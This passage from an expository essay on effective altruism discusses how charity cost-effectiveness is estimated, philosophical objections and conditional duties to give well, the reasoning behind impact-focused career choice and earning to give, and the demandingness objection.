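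Such differences are common. GiveWell (2021) describes two grants it made for the same medicine in March 2020. In Burkina Faso the medicine cost $6 per child, and saving a life cost about $2,000. In Chad it cost $8 per child, but saving a life cost about $8,000, mostly because malaria killed fewer people there.

### What the next dollar does

Nadia's gift will fund whatever the charity does with the next $4,000 it receives, which depends on how much money it already has. In an invented example from GiveWell, $1 million of nets sent to the places with the most malaria saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million of nets sent to places with less malaria saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average for the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but if the charity already has the first $1 million, the figure that matters to Nadia is $8,000.

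Other donors can change what Nadia's donation in effect funds. Suppose GiveWell has $15 million to allocate. The best use for it is a vitamin A programme that needs $5 million, and the next best is a net programme that needs $20 million. If Nadia gives her $4,000 to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell can fill that gap with $4,000 less of its own money and will spend the difference on nets, so her donation in effect pays for nets.

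Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, turns this into an objection. If small donors stopped giving to the recommended charities, Gabriel thinks, at least one large foundation would very probably make up the shortfall. Small donors would then be freeing up money for a foundation that already has plenty, instead of preventing malaria as they suppose. But the freed money still does some good. If the foundation spends it on the next-best health programme, little is lost, and GiveWell tries to measure the loss in its sixth step. The objection is much stronger if the foundation would otherwise have left the money unspent for years or spent it on something that Nadia doesn't value.

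The next dollar donated may soon do less good than it does now. In November 2026, Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, would bring their funding of GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. Reid accepts that more money lowers the value of each further grant, but still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can fund. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered only grants that it judged at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective. A dollar at the threshold therefore already did about half as much good as an average one.

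### Risk and moral weights

Some programmes might achieve a great deal or almost nothing. GiveWell thinks this is true of deworming, the treatment of children for intestinal worms, and it judges such programmes by their expected value. To find a gift's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. Suppose one charity would certainly save one child with Nadia's $4,000, while another has a one-in-ten chance of saving twenty children and will otherwise save nobody. Giving to the second charity has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2 lives, so it counts as the better gift, even though it will probably save nobody.

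Besides estimates of expected value, GiveWell considers the strength of the evidence and a charity's track record, because a high estimate is often based on a guess.

Comparing a programme that prevents deaths with one that raises incomes also requires a judgement about how much each outcome is worth. GiveWell assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 134 to saving a five-year-old's life. If $4,000 could either save one five-year-old or double the consumption of 100 people for a year, GiveWell's moral weights would favour saving the child, by 134 to 100. Someone who valued the child's life at 80 would favour raising consumption instead, without disputing any of the facts.

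The weights used to come from GiveWell's own staff. In 2019, it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya how they would trade preventing deaths against higher incomes (GiveWell, 2025). They put more weight on preventing deaths than the staff had. GiveWell then combined the survey with its earlier work and set the value of preventing a death at 100, which it now adjusts for the person's age. Asking people who live with these risks is surely better than guessing on their behalf, though 2,000 people in two countries can't represent everyone the charities reach.

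### What the average hides

From 2009 to 2023 GiveWell directed $1.15 billion to its current top charities, and it estimates that this money will save about 270,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. It also estimates that all the money it directed up to 2025, including money for other programmes, will prevent over 430,000 deaths. Dividing the full $3.5 billion it has directed by that number would overstate the cost per life, at about $8,100, because many grants had other aims and some of the money was directed in 2026.

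This total is an estimate built from calculations like the one for Nigeria, and the figures for the early years are even cruder. For an older version of the total, GiveWell had never estimated the effects of its grants from 2009 to 2019, so it assumed that a dollar given in those years had done about as much good as an average dollar in 2021. It thought this probably understated the true figure, since its charities' programmes seemed to be getting less cost-effective over time.

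The models may also count the same child more than once. Many children take malaria medicine every year until they are five, and GiveWell's models treat the lives saved each year as different lives. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* considers whether a small group of very vulnerable children is saved again and again. In the worst case, the models would overstate the benefit by 80 per cent. According to a summary of the paper on the movement's online forum, GiveWell's best guess is about 10 per cent, partly because most deaths under five happen in the first year or two of life.

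Most donors don't expect charities to differ much in effectiveness. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked members of the public to compare the best charities for the global poor with the average one. People typically guessed that the best were about 1.5 times as effective, while experts put the figure at about 100. People who were told about the difference gave more to the better charity. Giving Multiplier, a scheme that tops up gifts which donors split between a favourite charity and a highly rated one, cites the paper as evidence on its home page, *We match donations to the charities of your choice*.

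The experts' figure is an estimate too, and very large differences deserve some suspicion. In 2011 GiveWell checked one published estimate from a standard reference work on disease control and found errors that had made it wrong by a factor of about 100. Still, much smaller differences would matter to Nadia. If one charity saves three children for what another spends to save one, her choice between them matters even if no charity could save a hundred.

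### Measurement and people who are hard to reach

Gabriel worries that the method favours whatever is easy to measure. Randomised trials, which give a programme to some people or villages at random and compare them with the rest, work well for pills and bed nets. They are much less useful for a national campaign or a project that takes decades. When Gabriel was writing, all but one of the top charities recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with plenty of trials.

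A single measure of health can also leave out things that people value. Gabriel imagines a donor who must choose between two national plans for HIV. One spends everything on condoms, which prevent more harm per dollar than drugs for people who already have the virus. The other spends 90 per cent on condoms and 10 per cent on the drugs. The first plan provides more years of healthy life per dollar, but most governments and affected populations have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that people may reasonably prefer to live in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill.

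Chappell replies that anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for a harmful bias once she recognises it. Effective altruism also allows evidence other than trials. Someone who thinks civil rights activism has greatly improved society can use that history to argue for more activism now. Many effective altruists already spend money on reducing the risk of human extinction, though nobody can test that work in a trial.

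This is a good defence of the principle, but Gabriel's complaint is mostly about practice, and people can't correct a bias they haven't noticed. The practice has changed since Gabriel wrote. Of the $427 million GiveWell directed in 2025, 71 per cent went to programmes outside its top charities, and some of its grants that year were for promoting policy changes. That doesn't prove the bias has gone, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method can recommend only pills and nets.

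Another objection is that giving where it does the most good means abandoning people who are expensive to help. Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, told a magazine in 2016 that a given sum might send only a few children to school in South Sudan, where the barriers are high, and many more in Bangladesh. He thought Oxfam shouldn't leave South Sudan for that reason. Gabriel describes a similar choice between two anti-poverty programmes. One lifts many literate men in cities out of poverty. The other helps disabled people and illiterate widows in the countryside, who are worse off but harder to help. In such cases, a donor who always chose the larger total benefit would pass over the poorest people.

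Chappell replies to Goldring with an example in which Oxfam could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or another 1,000 in Bangladesh. If it chooses South Sudan, 900 more children go without schooling. Chappell argues that the Bangladeshi children are just as real as the South Sudanese children, and that it would be unfair to pass them over because the charity has already helped others in their country.

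That reply works if all the children are equally badly off. If the South Sudanese children are much worse off, a donor might reasonably give them extra weight, but each South Sudanese child would need to count for more than ten Bangladeshi children to reverse the result. Gabriel suggests that charity evaluators offer such weightings to donors who want them. Donors who accept the objection can therefore still compare charities, but they need to decide openly how much extra weight the worst-off should get. Charity evaluators can also find good programmes in very poor places; GiveWell, for example, made grants in South Sudan, Somalia and Chad in 2025.

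### Does aid do harm that nobody counts?

The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in *Wired* in 2024 that GiveWell tells donors too little about the harm its recommended charities may do. Larry Temkin's *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) raises the broader worry that outside aid can prop up bad governments and make them less answerable to their people. Gabriel also cites evidence that governments sometimes lose the ability to provide services when outside organisations provide them instead, which hurts the worst-off most.

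GiveWell adjusts its estimates up or down by a rough percentage for some side effects, such as the drug resistance that malaria medicine may encourage. The slow decline of a health ministry is harder to adjust for, and GiveWell says its estimates don't include every good and bad effect. But the size of the harm also matters. A 10 per cent reduction would lower the benefit of a $4,000 gift from one life saved to 0.9. To do no good overall, the gift would have to cause harm as bad as a child's death. That is conceivable for large payments to a corrupt government, but it seems much less likely for malaria medicine.

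Temkin had also raised a more theoretical problem in 2019, and Clark and Pummer's *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* puts numbers on his example. Uhuru passes a reservoir in which a child is drowning. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage, a loss of 10,000 units. If she dives straight in, the watch's battery will slightly pollute the water, and each of the million people who drink it will lose 1 unit. Temkin thinks it is generally better for many people to bear a tiny burden each than for one person to bear a large one, so the best thing Uhuru can do is dive in. But suppose 30,000 other people face the same choice at the same reservoir, and they all dive in. Their watches cause each of the million people to lose 30,000 units, while their rescues spare 30,000 children a loss of 10,000 each. Each rescuer did the best thing available, but together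 they made matters worse. Donors would be in a similar position if each gift helped a child a great deal but slightly weakened a government that serves millions.

Clark and Pummer reply that Temkin's way of ranking outcomes conflicts with impartiality. If ten people have wellbeing levels from 1 to 10, and nine of them gain 2 units each while the best-off person falls from 10 to 2, the levels then run from 2 to 11. The person at each rank, from worst-off to best-off, is now 1 unit better off than the person who held that rank before. If it doesn't matter who has which level, the new outcome must be better. Temkin's principle implies that it is worse, because one person has suffered a large loss and the others have gained only a little.

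A donor who adds up wellbeing doesn't face the dilemma. By that count, Uhuru's dive takes a million units from the drinkers to spare the child 10,000, so it was never the best choice, even for her acting alone. The practical lesson is to include small harms to large numbers of people in the estimate for each gift, since Clark and Pummer note that people tend to ignore them. Temkin told them that pursuing effective altruism is likely to be permissible and laudable, though he did not think it the most laudable thing to do.

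### The all-or-nothing problem

If Nadia can find out, at least roughly, which charity would do more good, she still has to decide whether she must choose it. Most people think that both whether to give and where to give are up to the donor. But some rescues suggest otherwise. Joe Horton, in a 2017 article called *The All or Nothing Problem*, imagines two children whom a collapsing building is about to crush. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children by letting it crush your arms. Three claims about this case seem true:

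- You may do nothing, because losing the use of your arms is too much to demand.
- It is wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would cost you nothing more.
- If you are going to do one of two things, and one is wrong while the other is permissible, you ought to do the permissible one.

Together they imply that someone who isn't willing to save both children ought to let both die, which is absurd, because saving one child is surely better than saving none.

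Racism could lead someone to save only one person when he could save two. In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, McMahan (2018) describes a racist who can save either a white person alone or both that person and a black person, at the same great sacrifice to himself. He is willing to save the white person but not the black one. It is hard to believe that he morally ought to let both die.

Horton's solution is to deny that everyone may do nothing. Horton argues that our acts must be justifiable to the people they affect. A person who isn't willing to lose her arms can tell both children that the cost was too great. But someone who would lose them to save one child can't say this to the other, so she must save both.

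In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Theron Pummer applies similar reasoning to charity. Nadia may be free to keep her $4,000 because giving it away would be a real sacrifice. But the sacrifice is the same whichever charity she chooses, so it doesn't justify choosing the one that saves fewer children. On this view she has a conditional obligation. She may keep the money, but if she gives it to either charity, she must choose the better one. She needn't spend months on research, though, and Horton makes an exception for donors who have an adequate personal reason to prefer the less effective charity.

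A conditional obligation would let effective altruists say that much charitable giving is wrong without saying that anyone has to give. It would be much weaker than the claim that our only obligation is to do the most good, since a person could satisfy the conditional obligation by giving nothing.

### Is a donation like a rescue?

Some philosophers doubt that the reasoning about rescues carries over to donations. Thomas Sinclair argued against this step in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to Be Effective Altruists?* (2018). McMahan, who considers himself an advocate of effective altruism, also came to doubt it. He begins with the will of Leona Helmsley, an American businesswoman who left between $3 billion and $8 billion, almost all of it to a charitable trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. She had deleted a clause about medical care for the poor.

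In Horton's case, saving both children is no worse for the child the rescuer would have saved anyway. But if Helmsley had left her money to poor people, the dogs would have been worse off. Most gifts are like Helmsley's in this way, because a donor who switches to a better charity takes help away from the people the first charity would have helped.

An example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan shows that this doesn't settle the matter. Someone enters a burning building at great risk, finds a child and a caged bird, and has only one hand free. She picks up the bird. Saving the child would have been worse for the bird, but she has clearly done wrong. McMahan thinks it makes no difference if she loves birds and dislikes people. The danger meant she didn't have to go in, but once she is inside, she must save the child because doing so requires almost no further sacrifice.

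McMahan's explanation depends on the order of events. The rescuer has already taken the risk when she chooses between the child and the bird. He then imagines a larger building in which the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and there is time to use only one. Now the rescuer has to choose before she takes the risk, so if she goes in for the bird, she hasn't refused a chance to save the child without further risk. Most donors are in this position, because they choose a charity and part with the money at the same moment. So even if the original rescuer must save the child, it doesn't follow that Nadia must give to the better charity.

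It seems strange that so much should depend on which door the child is near, as McMahan admits. His view has worse implications too. Suppose a rescuer can defend someone from an attacker in two ways that are equally risky for the rescuer, only one of which would injure the attacker. If the order of choice and sacrifice is what matters, the rescuer may choose the one that injures the attacker. McMahan grants that this conflicts with the usual rule against unnecessary harm. He could reply that injuring people needs a justification that failing to help them doesn't. But the example makes Pummer's simpler idea look better, that a sacrifice can't justify choosing the worse option when the better one would require the same sacrifice.

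McMahan also suggests a way to soften both verdicts. An act might be wrong without being impermissible if it is better than some permissible alternative but another act ought to be done instead. The racist who saves only the white person would then act wrongly, but he would not be morally required to save nobody instead. A donor who chose a less effective charity might also act wrongly in this way, though McMahan finds that less plausible and isn't sure that the idea is coherent. It does fit a common reaction to wasteful gifts, which is to think that the donor should have done better without wishing that she had kept the money.

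On his explanation, someone who has pledged a tenth of her income can't use the sacrifice as an excuse when she later chooses where the money goes, because she is no longer free to keep it. The same applies to a person who has put money in a charitable fund and can't take it back, and to the staff of a foundation. Their choice comes after the sacrifice, as it does for the rescuer already inside the building. Many committed effective altruists are in this position, so they may be bound to give effectively even if ordinary donors are not. They could still object that they would lose the chance to support a cause they love, but McMahan thinks this loss is too small to excuse leaving a child to die in the fire.

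### Do effective altruists need a stronger duty?

Berkey (2020) argues in *Effectiveness and Demandingness* that conditional obligations to give effectively cover only a narrow range of real gifts. Some philosophers had hoped that these obligations would let effective altruists criticise ineffective giving without taking a position on how much people must give. Berkey concludes that effective altruists have to accept that well-off people have at least fairly demanding obligations, whether or not they choose to give. McMahan similarly recommends defending the view that morality requires much more of us than most people suppose.

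If Nadia has an unconditional duty to give $4,000 to people in desperate need, she can't say that the money was hers to keep, and the order in which she chooses and makes the sacrifice no longer matters. She would need some other reason for saving one child when she could save three. McMahan takes this furthest in the case of Helmsley, who in his view had no moral right to most of her fortune. He thinks it should arguably have gone wherever it would do the most good, with some priority for the worst-off. Nadia could still direct any money she gives beyond what she owes, and McMahan's doubts about conditional obligations would apply to it.

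The duty to give would have to come first, though, and that duty doesn't by itself settle where people must give. Someone might owe a tenth of her income to good causes in general, as a club member owes a fee, and be free to choose among them. Singer's argument avoids this problem because it starts from particular harms that a donor can prevent. Each child Nadia could save is a reason to give, so she has stronger reasons to give where her money would save more children.

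Berkey's conclusion also depends on his assumption about what effective altruists want to say. If they want to say that most ineffective donors do wrong, they seem to need a demanding duty. Chappell doesn't say this. He treats effective giving as better but not obligatory, and thinks that only very wasteful choices deserve criticism. Even so, he points out that giving *more* costs the donor something, while giving *better* usually doesn't, so there is less excuse for a badly chosen gift than for a small one.

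## How do proponents justify choosing a career by its impact?

Nadia's $4,000 is a small part of what she can offer other people. A typical career lasts about 80,000 hours, or forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. That is about a third of her waking time over those years, and her work will earn most of the money she can ever give away. If it matters which charity gets her $4,000, it seems to matter far more which job she takes.

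The career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours is named after this number. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in July 2011, according to the entry *80,000 Hours* on the EA Forum, the movement's online forum. By early 2026 its staff had advised over 7,500 people one to one, and over 3,000 people had told the organization that its advice led them to change to a career with more impact.

Proponents judge a job by its counterfactual impact. They argue that a prospective surgeon shouldn't measure the good she would do by the number of operations she would perform, since another surgeon would have done most of them.

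### Sophie's two job offers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate, Sophie, choosing between two jobs. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job that pays $150,000 on average, give away $100,000 a year and live on the rest. MacAskill argues, for four reasons, that the lucrative job usually makes more of a difference, even though "making a difference" is why most people would call the charity job more ethical.

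Sophie's $100,000 would pay for two charity workers, one to do the job she turned down and one extra. She can also donate to any cause, including the best charity, where she probably couldn't get a job. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median programme. If the evidence favours a different cause in thirty years, she can redirect her donations at once, whereas an expert in poverty relief can't easily become an expert in green technology.

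The last reason is replaceability, the likelihood that someone else would do much the same work if Sophie didn't take the job. Charity jobs attract many applicants. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would save nine. By taking the job, she saves only one more life a week than the charity would have saved without her. Someone else would also take the lucrative job if she refused it, but that person would probably give very little away. So almost all of Sophie's donations are money that charities wouldn't otherwise have had.

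MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could donate enough to pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. Together, these guesses make donating 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as good as working for that charity.

MacAskill's conclusion, which he calls the Weak Claim, is that it is typically ethically better to donate from a well-paid, innocuous career than to work for a charity. A career is innocuous if there is no strong reason against it apart from its consequences, and his examples include engineering, pharmacy and flying planes. He says he is ranking careers by the strength of the altruistic reasons to choose them, not asking what anyone is obliged to do. Sophie could therefore accept the whole argument and still take the charity job, or become a novelist,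 without doing anything wrong.

The factor of ten is the weakest number. It assumes that Sophie, who knows enough to donate to one of the best charities, would work for an ordinary one. If she can get a job at the kind of charity she would donate to, the advantage falls from 40 to 4. The 60-fold estimate comes from the disease-control reference work in which GiveWell found a hundredfold error in 2011, although MacAskill's factor of ten is much more cautious.

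### A charity worker, a doctor and a banker

GiveWell's figures suggest that it costs about $5,000 to save a life, so someone in a $50,000 job at one of the best charities might save ten lives a year. If Sophie would save ten and her replacement nine, her taking the job would save one more life a year.

Suppose Sophie could also become a doctor in Britain. Todd estimated in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026) that a doctor there saves about one life for every ten years of work, and 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* puts the average at roughly three lives in a career. Todd reasons that health care has added only a couple of years to life expectancy, and that doctors share the credit with nurses and hospitals. Rich countries also have so many doctors that one more adds little, and if Sophie doesn't take her place at medical school, someone else will.

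As a banker, Sophie could give $100,000 a year and save twenty lives. Americans who earn between $100,000 and $200,000 give away about 2.6 per cent of their income, so a typical banker in her place might give $3,900. That would save less than one life even if it all went to the best charities. Sophie would therefore save at least nineteen more lives a year than the banker she replaces.

The table shows how many lives Sophie's decision would save each year. The right-hand column applies if nobody would take her place and the charity couldn't make good use of the salary it saved. It is also based on the generous assumption that the doctor's figure would then rise tenfold.

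| Career | Someone nearly as good would take the job | Nobody would take the job |
|---|---|---|
| Charity worker | 1 | 10 |
| Doctor in Britain | 0.1 | 1 |
| Banker who gives $100,000 | 19 | 20 |

The banker comes out ahead of the charity worker in both columns, by about nineteen to one in the first but only two to one in the second. A further modest change puts the charity worker ahead. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers effective how much in donations they would give up to keep a key member of staff, they often named hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If Sophie would be worth $300,000 a year to the charity, her work there would do as much good as saving sixty lives, three times as many as her donations would save.

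Replacement is also more complicated than the left-hand column suggests. Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that it sets off a chain, because the applicant whom Sophie beats goes on to do something else. Suppose he takes a job at a second charity and saves nine lives a year, where the person he beats would have saved eight. That person moves to a third charity and saves eight, where the next applicant would have saved seven and instead leaves charity work. Sophie's decision has then saved 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 lives a year. But if the first applicant fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, her decision has saved 1 + 9 = 10, as many as if nobody could have replaced her. Such posts are common where a skill is in high demand, according to the online essay *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*.

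Even someone whose work others would certainly have done later can make a great difference by doing it sooner. The doctor David Nalin helped discover that drinking water with salt and sugar treats dehydration from diarrhoea. Todd accepts that somebody else would eventually have discovered this. But if a treatment saves a million children a year, introducing it a month earlier saves over 80,000.

*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) concedes that 80,000 Hours had overstated the importance of replaceability. Its staff now thought that people who fit a job well are probably hard to replace, and that nobody should be confident a job does little good without an analysis as detailed as the one they had done for doctors. The method stays the same, but its answer depends on facts about particular employers that a 22-year-old will rarely know.

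### Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The idea is older than effective altruism. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers in the eighteenth century to gain, save and give all they could, without hurting their neighbours. Unger suggested in *Living High and Letting Die* that it would be good, and perhaps obligatory, for academics who could earn much more in business to switch careers and give away most of the extra money. 80,000 Hours started using the term "earning to give" in 2011, and hundreds of people have since taken up the idea.

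Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, was one of the best-known people to choose a high-paying job in order to donate more. In 2012 he could earn about $250,000 at Google, while the head of a non-profit might earn $65,000. He and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about half their income in some years. By late 2022 they had donated about $2 million, half of it to charities GiveWell recommended, and Kaufman estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives.

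He left Google that year to work on an early-warning system for pandemics. He thinks he does much more good there than he could by donating, because the project has enough money but too few skilled people. Many people in the movement came to the same view about their own causes. According to the blog post *The career and the community* (2019), effective altruists first heard that the movement mainly lacked money, and then that it mainly lacked talent. The second message misled many able graduates who had no specialised skills yet. They couldn't find jobs at the movement's organisations and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours then began to talk about shortages of particular skills.

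80,000 Hours has put less emphasis on earning to give since around 2015. In its current career guide, *Which careers help the most people?* calls earning to give "mostly" a baseline. The organisation thinks many people could save 100 lives or more that way, but that most readers would do more good by spreading neglected ideas, doing research, working in government and policy, or building effective organisations. It recommends earning to give mainly to people who suit a well-paid career and don't fit the alternatives, or who want to support a cause that is short of money. It tells readers to turn down harmful jobs, however much they could donate, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he was earning to give, as a warning.

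The biggest recent change is in the choice of problem to work on. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its staff thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that it carried serious risks, and that few people were working to reduce them. They therefore planned little or no research on careers in unrelated fields, though they didn't think that everyone should work on AI. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarises, Todd says that organisations working on AI risk need managers, writers and policy experts as well as technical researchers, and he lists donating as one way to help without changing jobs.

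80,000 Hours reasons much as MacAskill did in 2014, but its estimates of which causes are most important and what they lack have changed. The change also supports one of his original arguments, because a person who trained for a career in global health on the advice of 2012 can't move her skills to AI policy as easily as a donor can move her money.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has a doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the laboratory will carry on without him, and if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and will pursue the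 research with more zeal.

Because someone else would take the job if George refused, he seems to have a decisive reason to accept it. If he accepts, his family is better off and the weapons are developed more slowly, so an act consequentialist would normally conclude that he ought to accept and that refusing would be wrong.

Williams objects to this answer and even more to the way of reaching it. Act consequentialism compares outcomes without regard to who brings them about, so it makes George as responsible for what his rival will do if he refuses as for what he does himself. George should then spend his life on weapons if his rival is keen, but not if the rival is lazy. His opposition to these weapons counts only because it will make him unhappy in the job, and that unhappiness is weighed against everybody else's gains and losses. But his opposition is one of the convictions around which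 he has built his life, and he doesn't think of it as a preference he can trade against other people's. Williams argues that a theory which tells him to drop it whenever the total comes out against him attacks his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and what he believes in.

One reply is to count more of the effects of George taking the job. He would be miserable, his work would suffer, his marriage might too, and a reluctant chemist may not be able to slow a laboratory down for long. MacAskill discusses similar dangers for people who earn to give, such as burning out, failing to get the job, or adopting their colleagues' values. Such effects may well change which choice does the most good in real cases. But if slowing the research would prevent even a few deaths, George's unhappiness could hardly outweigh them. The reply also doesn't answer Williams's complaint, since it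 still treats George's conviction as a source of distress to be weighed against other effects.

Another reply is to add a constraint on harmful work, so that George may not help to make weapons even if his refusal leads to more of them. This agrees with Williams's verdict, but anyone who accepts the constraint has given up act consequentialism. The constraint also doesn't address everything that worried Williams. MacAskill mentions a musician who refuses to write Christmas jingles because she wants to make music she thinks is worthwhile. The jingles would harm nobody, so the constraint doesn't forbid them, yet writing them for forty years might damage her integrity as much as working in the laboratory would damage George's.

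Some consequentialists accept that George should take the job. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer reasons similarly about a soldier who would rather go to the front than guard a death camp, but whose replacement at the camp may be a sadist. On this view, George should ask why he hates chemical weapons. If he hates them for what they do to people, his own conviction favours slowing their development.

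MacAskill uses a version of this argument, although he grants for the sake of discussion that Williams is right about George. He says many graduates have no deep commitment against working in finance or oil, and such a commitment can rest on a mistake. If a climate campaigner hates oil companies only because they harm the climate, she should be willing to work for one and fund climate projects with her salary. His example is Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx by working at a capitalist firm he hated. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

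Engels's example shows that a person can sometimes serve his convictions by doing work he despises, but Engels made that sacrifice for a project of his own. George's case would be similar if he had decided to spend his life obstructing the laboratory from inside. On the consequentialist account, he must take the job even if he has never wanted to do that. Some people's convictions are also about what they themselves do. A pacifist may refuse to make bombs even if he knows that his refusal won't reduce the number made.

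### Can replaceability excuse harm?

MacAskill goes further and defends what he calls the Strong Claim, that it is often better to donate from a higher-paid but morally controversial career than from a lower-paid innocuous one. Controversial careers include jobs in the oil industry, the arms industry and some parts of finance. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or child trafficker.

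MacAskill's first argument is about jobs that leave nobody worse off. If Sophie becomes an engineer at an oil company, she takes a job that someone else would have done. She cares about the climate, so she will cause no more emissions than her replacement, and perhaps fewer. The people whom climate change hurts most would want her to take the job, because they lose nothing and might gain from her donations. MacAskill compares her to Jim, another of Williams's characters, who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth who would die anyway. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

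The assumption about emissions is doubtful. MacAskill supposes that a good employer hires the best applicant, so Sophie's replacement at the charity would be slightly worse at the job. By the same reasoning, she would be slightly better than her replacement at producing oil. He also says that controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people want them, but the more people turn such jobs down, the harder it is for the company to replace any one of them. The argument also seems to allow too much. If a hit man's victim would have been killed by someone else anyway, and the hit man donates his fee, nobody is worse off. MacAskill answers that few decent people could do such work, that it would discredit earning to give, and that there are other strong moral reasons against it. Those other reasons must then apply even when no victim is worse off, which makes it harder to see why similar reasons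 could never apply to milder harms.

MacAskill's second argument covers jobs in which a worker harms different people from those her replacement would have harmed. A trader who speculates on wheat, for example, may make food prices less stable for the poor. MacAskill says that this harm is a foreseen side effect, like the civilian deaths when a bomber destroys an ammunition factory to end a war sooner. Taking the job can be the better choice if her donations do much more good than her trading does harm. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

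Schindler's case shows that working for a terrible organisation isn't always wrong. But he sabotaged production and rescued people the regime meant to kill, which is very different from doing an ordinary job well and giving to an unrelated charity. 80,000 Hours advises its readers that they are probably not in Schindler's position, and that they should refuse a job that seems morally wrong even if the benefits appear to outweigh the harm.

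Focusing on replaceability also makes it easy to overlook harm that many people do together. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen on how much everyone who packaged mortgages for resale would have to donate to undo the damage: "More than they have ever made." Each of them could truthfully have said that someone else would have done the job. If that were a full excuse, nobody would be to blame for the result. Whether a person is replaceable affects how much difference her refusal would make, but it doesn't settle whether she shares responsibility for what she helps to do. Most people treat good work the same way, and would thank Sophie for the ten lives she saved at the charity even if a rival would have saved nine of them.

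### Maximising over a working life

A donor can give a tenth of her income to the charity she thinks will do the most good and spend the rest as she likes. A career is harder to divide. It largely determines where she lives, who her colleagues are and what she becomes good at, so choosing it entirely for its impact affects most of her life.

This also weakens the argument for a conditional obligation when it is applied to jobs. Pummer argued that Nadia gives up the same $4,000 whichever charity she picks, so the cost can't justify picking the worse one. But two jobs rarely require the same sacrifice. In *The bittersweetness of replaceability*, Rieber (2015) describes planning to save lives as an infectious-disease researcher, then realising that she would at best replace applicants who were about as good. She became depressed as she finished a degree that no longer seemed useful. Even if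 she was right about her prospects, giving up a vocation is a much larger loss than donating to a different charity.

Earning a high salary in order to donate sometimes requires less sacrifice than taking a lower-paid job that helps people. Kaufman kept about twice as much money after his donations as the head of a non-profit earned, and he enjoyed his work. Todd points out that a graduate who becomes a teacher may give up two-thirds of what she could have earned, yet his mother worried that he couldn't afford to give away a tenth of his income. 80,000 Hours says that people do more good in work they enjoy and are good at, so personal interests and impact conflict less than they seem to. But it also says in a note to its guide that the best career for a person is unlikely to be the one that most benefits the world, and it leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each.

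Under the strong claim, that decision isn't theirs to make. If our only obligation is to do the most good, Sophie must take whichever job has the best results, leave it when a better one appears, and count her own enjoyment as no more important than anyone else's. MacAskill ranks careers but doesn't say that anyone must choose the top one. His last paragraph seems more demanding, though. It describes the hours that well-meaning graduates misspend in "ethical" careers as a moral catastrophe, with each graduate "allowing thousands to die". Lange (2016), in *Should you switch to an altruistic career?*, observes that people usually assume they are allowed to pursue projects that matter to them. A graduate who believed that her choice of job would leave thousands to die could not assume this.

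## Does the claim ask too much?

On the strong claim, Sophie may not decide how much her own enjoyment counts when she picks a job, and Nadia may not decide how much of her salary to keep. Many people take this as a sign that the claim must be false. The demandingness objection turns their reaction into an argument:

1. The strong claim requires ordinary well-off people to make extreme sacrifices.
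2. No true morality requires ordinary people to make extreme sacrifices.
3. So the strong claim is false.

Because the conclusion follows from the premises, anyone who holds the strong claim has to show either that the sacrifices are smaller than they look or that morality can require them.

### What one household would have to give up

Nadia takes home $50,000 a year. Economists often assume that the same percentage change in spending matters equally to everyone. If so, a dollar does about 139 times as much good for a person living on $360 a year as for Nadia (50,000 ÷ 360). Under the strong claim, she must keep giving until another dollar would help her as much as it would help the recipient. The last column shows how many lives she could save each year by giving to the best health charities instead, at about $5,000 a life.

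| Nadia gives | Nadia keeps | Value of the next dollar to someone on $360, relative to its value to her | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | 139 times | 0 |
| $5,000 | $45,000 | 125 times | 1 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | 69 times | 5 |
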